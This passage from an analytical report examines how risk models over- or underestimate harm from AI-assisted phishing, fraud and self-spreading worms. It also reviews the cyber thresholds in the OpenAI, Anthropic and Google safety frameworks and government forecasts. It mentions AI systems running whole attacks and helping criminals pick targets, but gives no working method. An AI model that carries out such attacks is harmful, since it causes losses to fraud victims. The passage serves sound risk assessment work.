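A risk model can overestimate harm by assuming a constant success rate or by using a click rate as the compromise rate. In the German experiment, which bypassed the filter, 10.4% of recipients clicked on the AI's tailored emails. If a filter let through 20% of such emails and 10% of clicks gave the attacker access, about 0.2% of the emails sent would lead to a compromise. A model that used 10.4% instead would overestimate the number of compromises by a factor of 50.

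Attack volume is easy to miscount because "attempt" can mean different things. In one of SaferAI's models, a criminal sends hundreds or thousands of phishing emails in a campaign, but the attack on a person begins only when that person clicks. With a delivery rate of 5% and a click rate of 4%, there is one click for every 500 emails. Multiplying the success rate per click by the number of emails would overstate the number of successful attacks 500-fold.

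Risk models also overstate harm when they count blocked attacks. Banks stopped most of the unauthorised fraud attempted in Britain in 2025, so a model that treated all of it as losses would overstate the harm by a factor of 3.4.

These errors multiply. Suppose a forecaster makes the 50-fold mistake about clicks and also assumes that ten times the attempts will bring ten times the compromises, when *e* is 0.5. The forecast would be about 160 times too high.

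### Where estimates come out too low

Estimates of the average loss can miss the rare attacks that cause most of the damage. Suppose that 999 compromises in 1,000 cost the victim $1,000 and the other one costs $10 million. The true average is about $11,000. But a researcher who collected 200 cases would have an 82% chance of finding no $10 million loss among them, and would then estimate the average at $1,000. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find extreme losses hard to estimate, and suggest modelling them separately.

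The problem may have distorted Murray and colleagues' own results. In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, estimated harm fell when attackers had late-2025 AI. The researchers attribute the drop partly to Claude's prediction that the tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to Claude giving narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the largest possible losses.

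Past averages can also be too low if AI helps criminals choose better targets, as EvilTokens did.

Models based on profit can miss attackers who want something other than money. Heiding and colleagues' model identifies when phishing stops being profitable, but a government that wants a rival's missile designs may continue well past that point. SaferAI's models include espionage and sabotage but express all harm in dollars. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this simplification leaves out psychological harm and deaths.

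A model that counts only AI's ability to write text will also underestimate its effects. Suppose that AI raises the click rate 1.5-fold, times logins better so that twice the share of clicks give access, and triples the number of stolen accounts a gang has time to exploit. If nothing else limits the gang, it will commit nine times as many thefts, but a model that included only the better emails would predict 1.5 times as many.

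SaferAI's models use ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack methods. Anthropic matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to ATT&CK's categories, but the catalogue had no category for an AI that runs a whole attack or changes its plan along the way. Anthropic considers such behaviour decisive for the speed and scale of an operation.

The four-factor formula also treats the number of attempts as fixed, although a successful attack can lead to more attempts. The clearest case is a computer worm, which copies itself from one machine to the next. If each infected machine infects two others, one infection leads to 1,024 new ones in the tenth round. The same process happens more slowly when criminals use a hijacked account to phish the victim's colleagues. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* is an attempt to estimate this risk from tests of AI's abilities, but it describes its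 estimates as highly uncertain because the sample was small and the evidence fragmentary.

### How AI companies treat volume

AI companies publish safety frameworks that specify which model abilities require stronger safeguards. These frameworks focus on disasters, so ordinary fraud mostly falls under other rules.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to addressing volume. A model reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI lists a greater volume of existing kinds of attack among the dangers at this level. The "Critical" level covers advanced intrusions, such as finding unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and exploiting them without human help.

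But OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent only harms that involve thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Losses reported to the FBI in 2025 totaled $20.9 billion, so even a tenfold increase would barely reach that range. OpenAI says its other safety measures cover many smaller harms.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly describes the risk as "large-scale sophisticated" cyberattacks, which AI might enable by lowering the barriers to entry. That description would cover an amateur newly able to break into hundreds of companies, but it fits a large volume of simple scam messages less well.

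These thresholds may change. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. Later that month, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research, but none specifically for cyberattacks. The policy covers catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves other harms to Anthropic's usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

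Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also addresses severe risks. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened the definitions of its "critical" levels to identify the threats that need the strictest measures. In April 2026, it added a new type of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas.

An AI model could help criminals steal $1,000 from each of a million people, a total of $1 billion, without reaching OpenAI's bar for severe harm. Murray and colleagues hope that regulators will eventually set limits in terms of expected harm, which could include such cases. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, which map how the factors in a risk depend on one another, to help set thresholds. SaferAI's models also use these networks. A network could make the chance of success depend on volume, but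 someone would still have to estimate how strongly.

### What governments and their advisers expect

According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, that report, a review by experts from many countries, documents growing criminal use of AI-generated text, audio, images and video, including for scams and fraud. Growth in use doesn't measure how many more people lose money.

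The review also found that nobody had reported an attack that ran autonomously from start to finish, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Chris Anley of the security company NCC Group told TechInformed that there is still a risk, because AI already lets less skilled attackers launch more attacks.

In its assessment to 2027, the NCSC expected the rise in attacks to come from improvements to existing methods rather than new kinds of attack. It also thought that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled attackers would still be needed. Progress since then, including the test on the hardened network, makes that second judgement look less certain.

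The NCSC states how confident it is that volume will rise, but not how large the rise will be. Its forecast is consistent with a 5% increase or a fivefold one, and with many different effects on the number of victims.

The NCSC also expected a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled attacks and a large number that don't. Such a divide would make any single value of *e* misleading. Suppose a group of well-protected organisations and a group of badly protected ones each suffer 50 compromises a year, and attackers then make ten times as many attempts on both. If *e* is 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, the well-protected group still suffers 50 compromises, but the other suffers 500. The badly protected group's share of compromises rises from half to 91%. The total rises 5.5-fold, which implies an *e* of about 0.26, although neither group has a value close to that.
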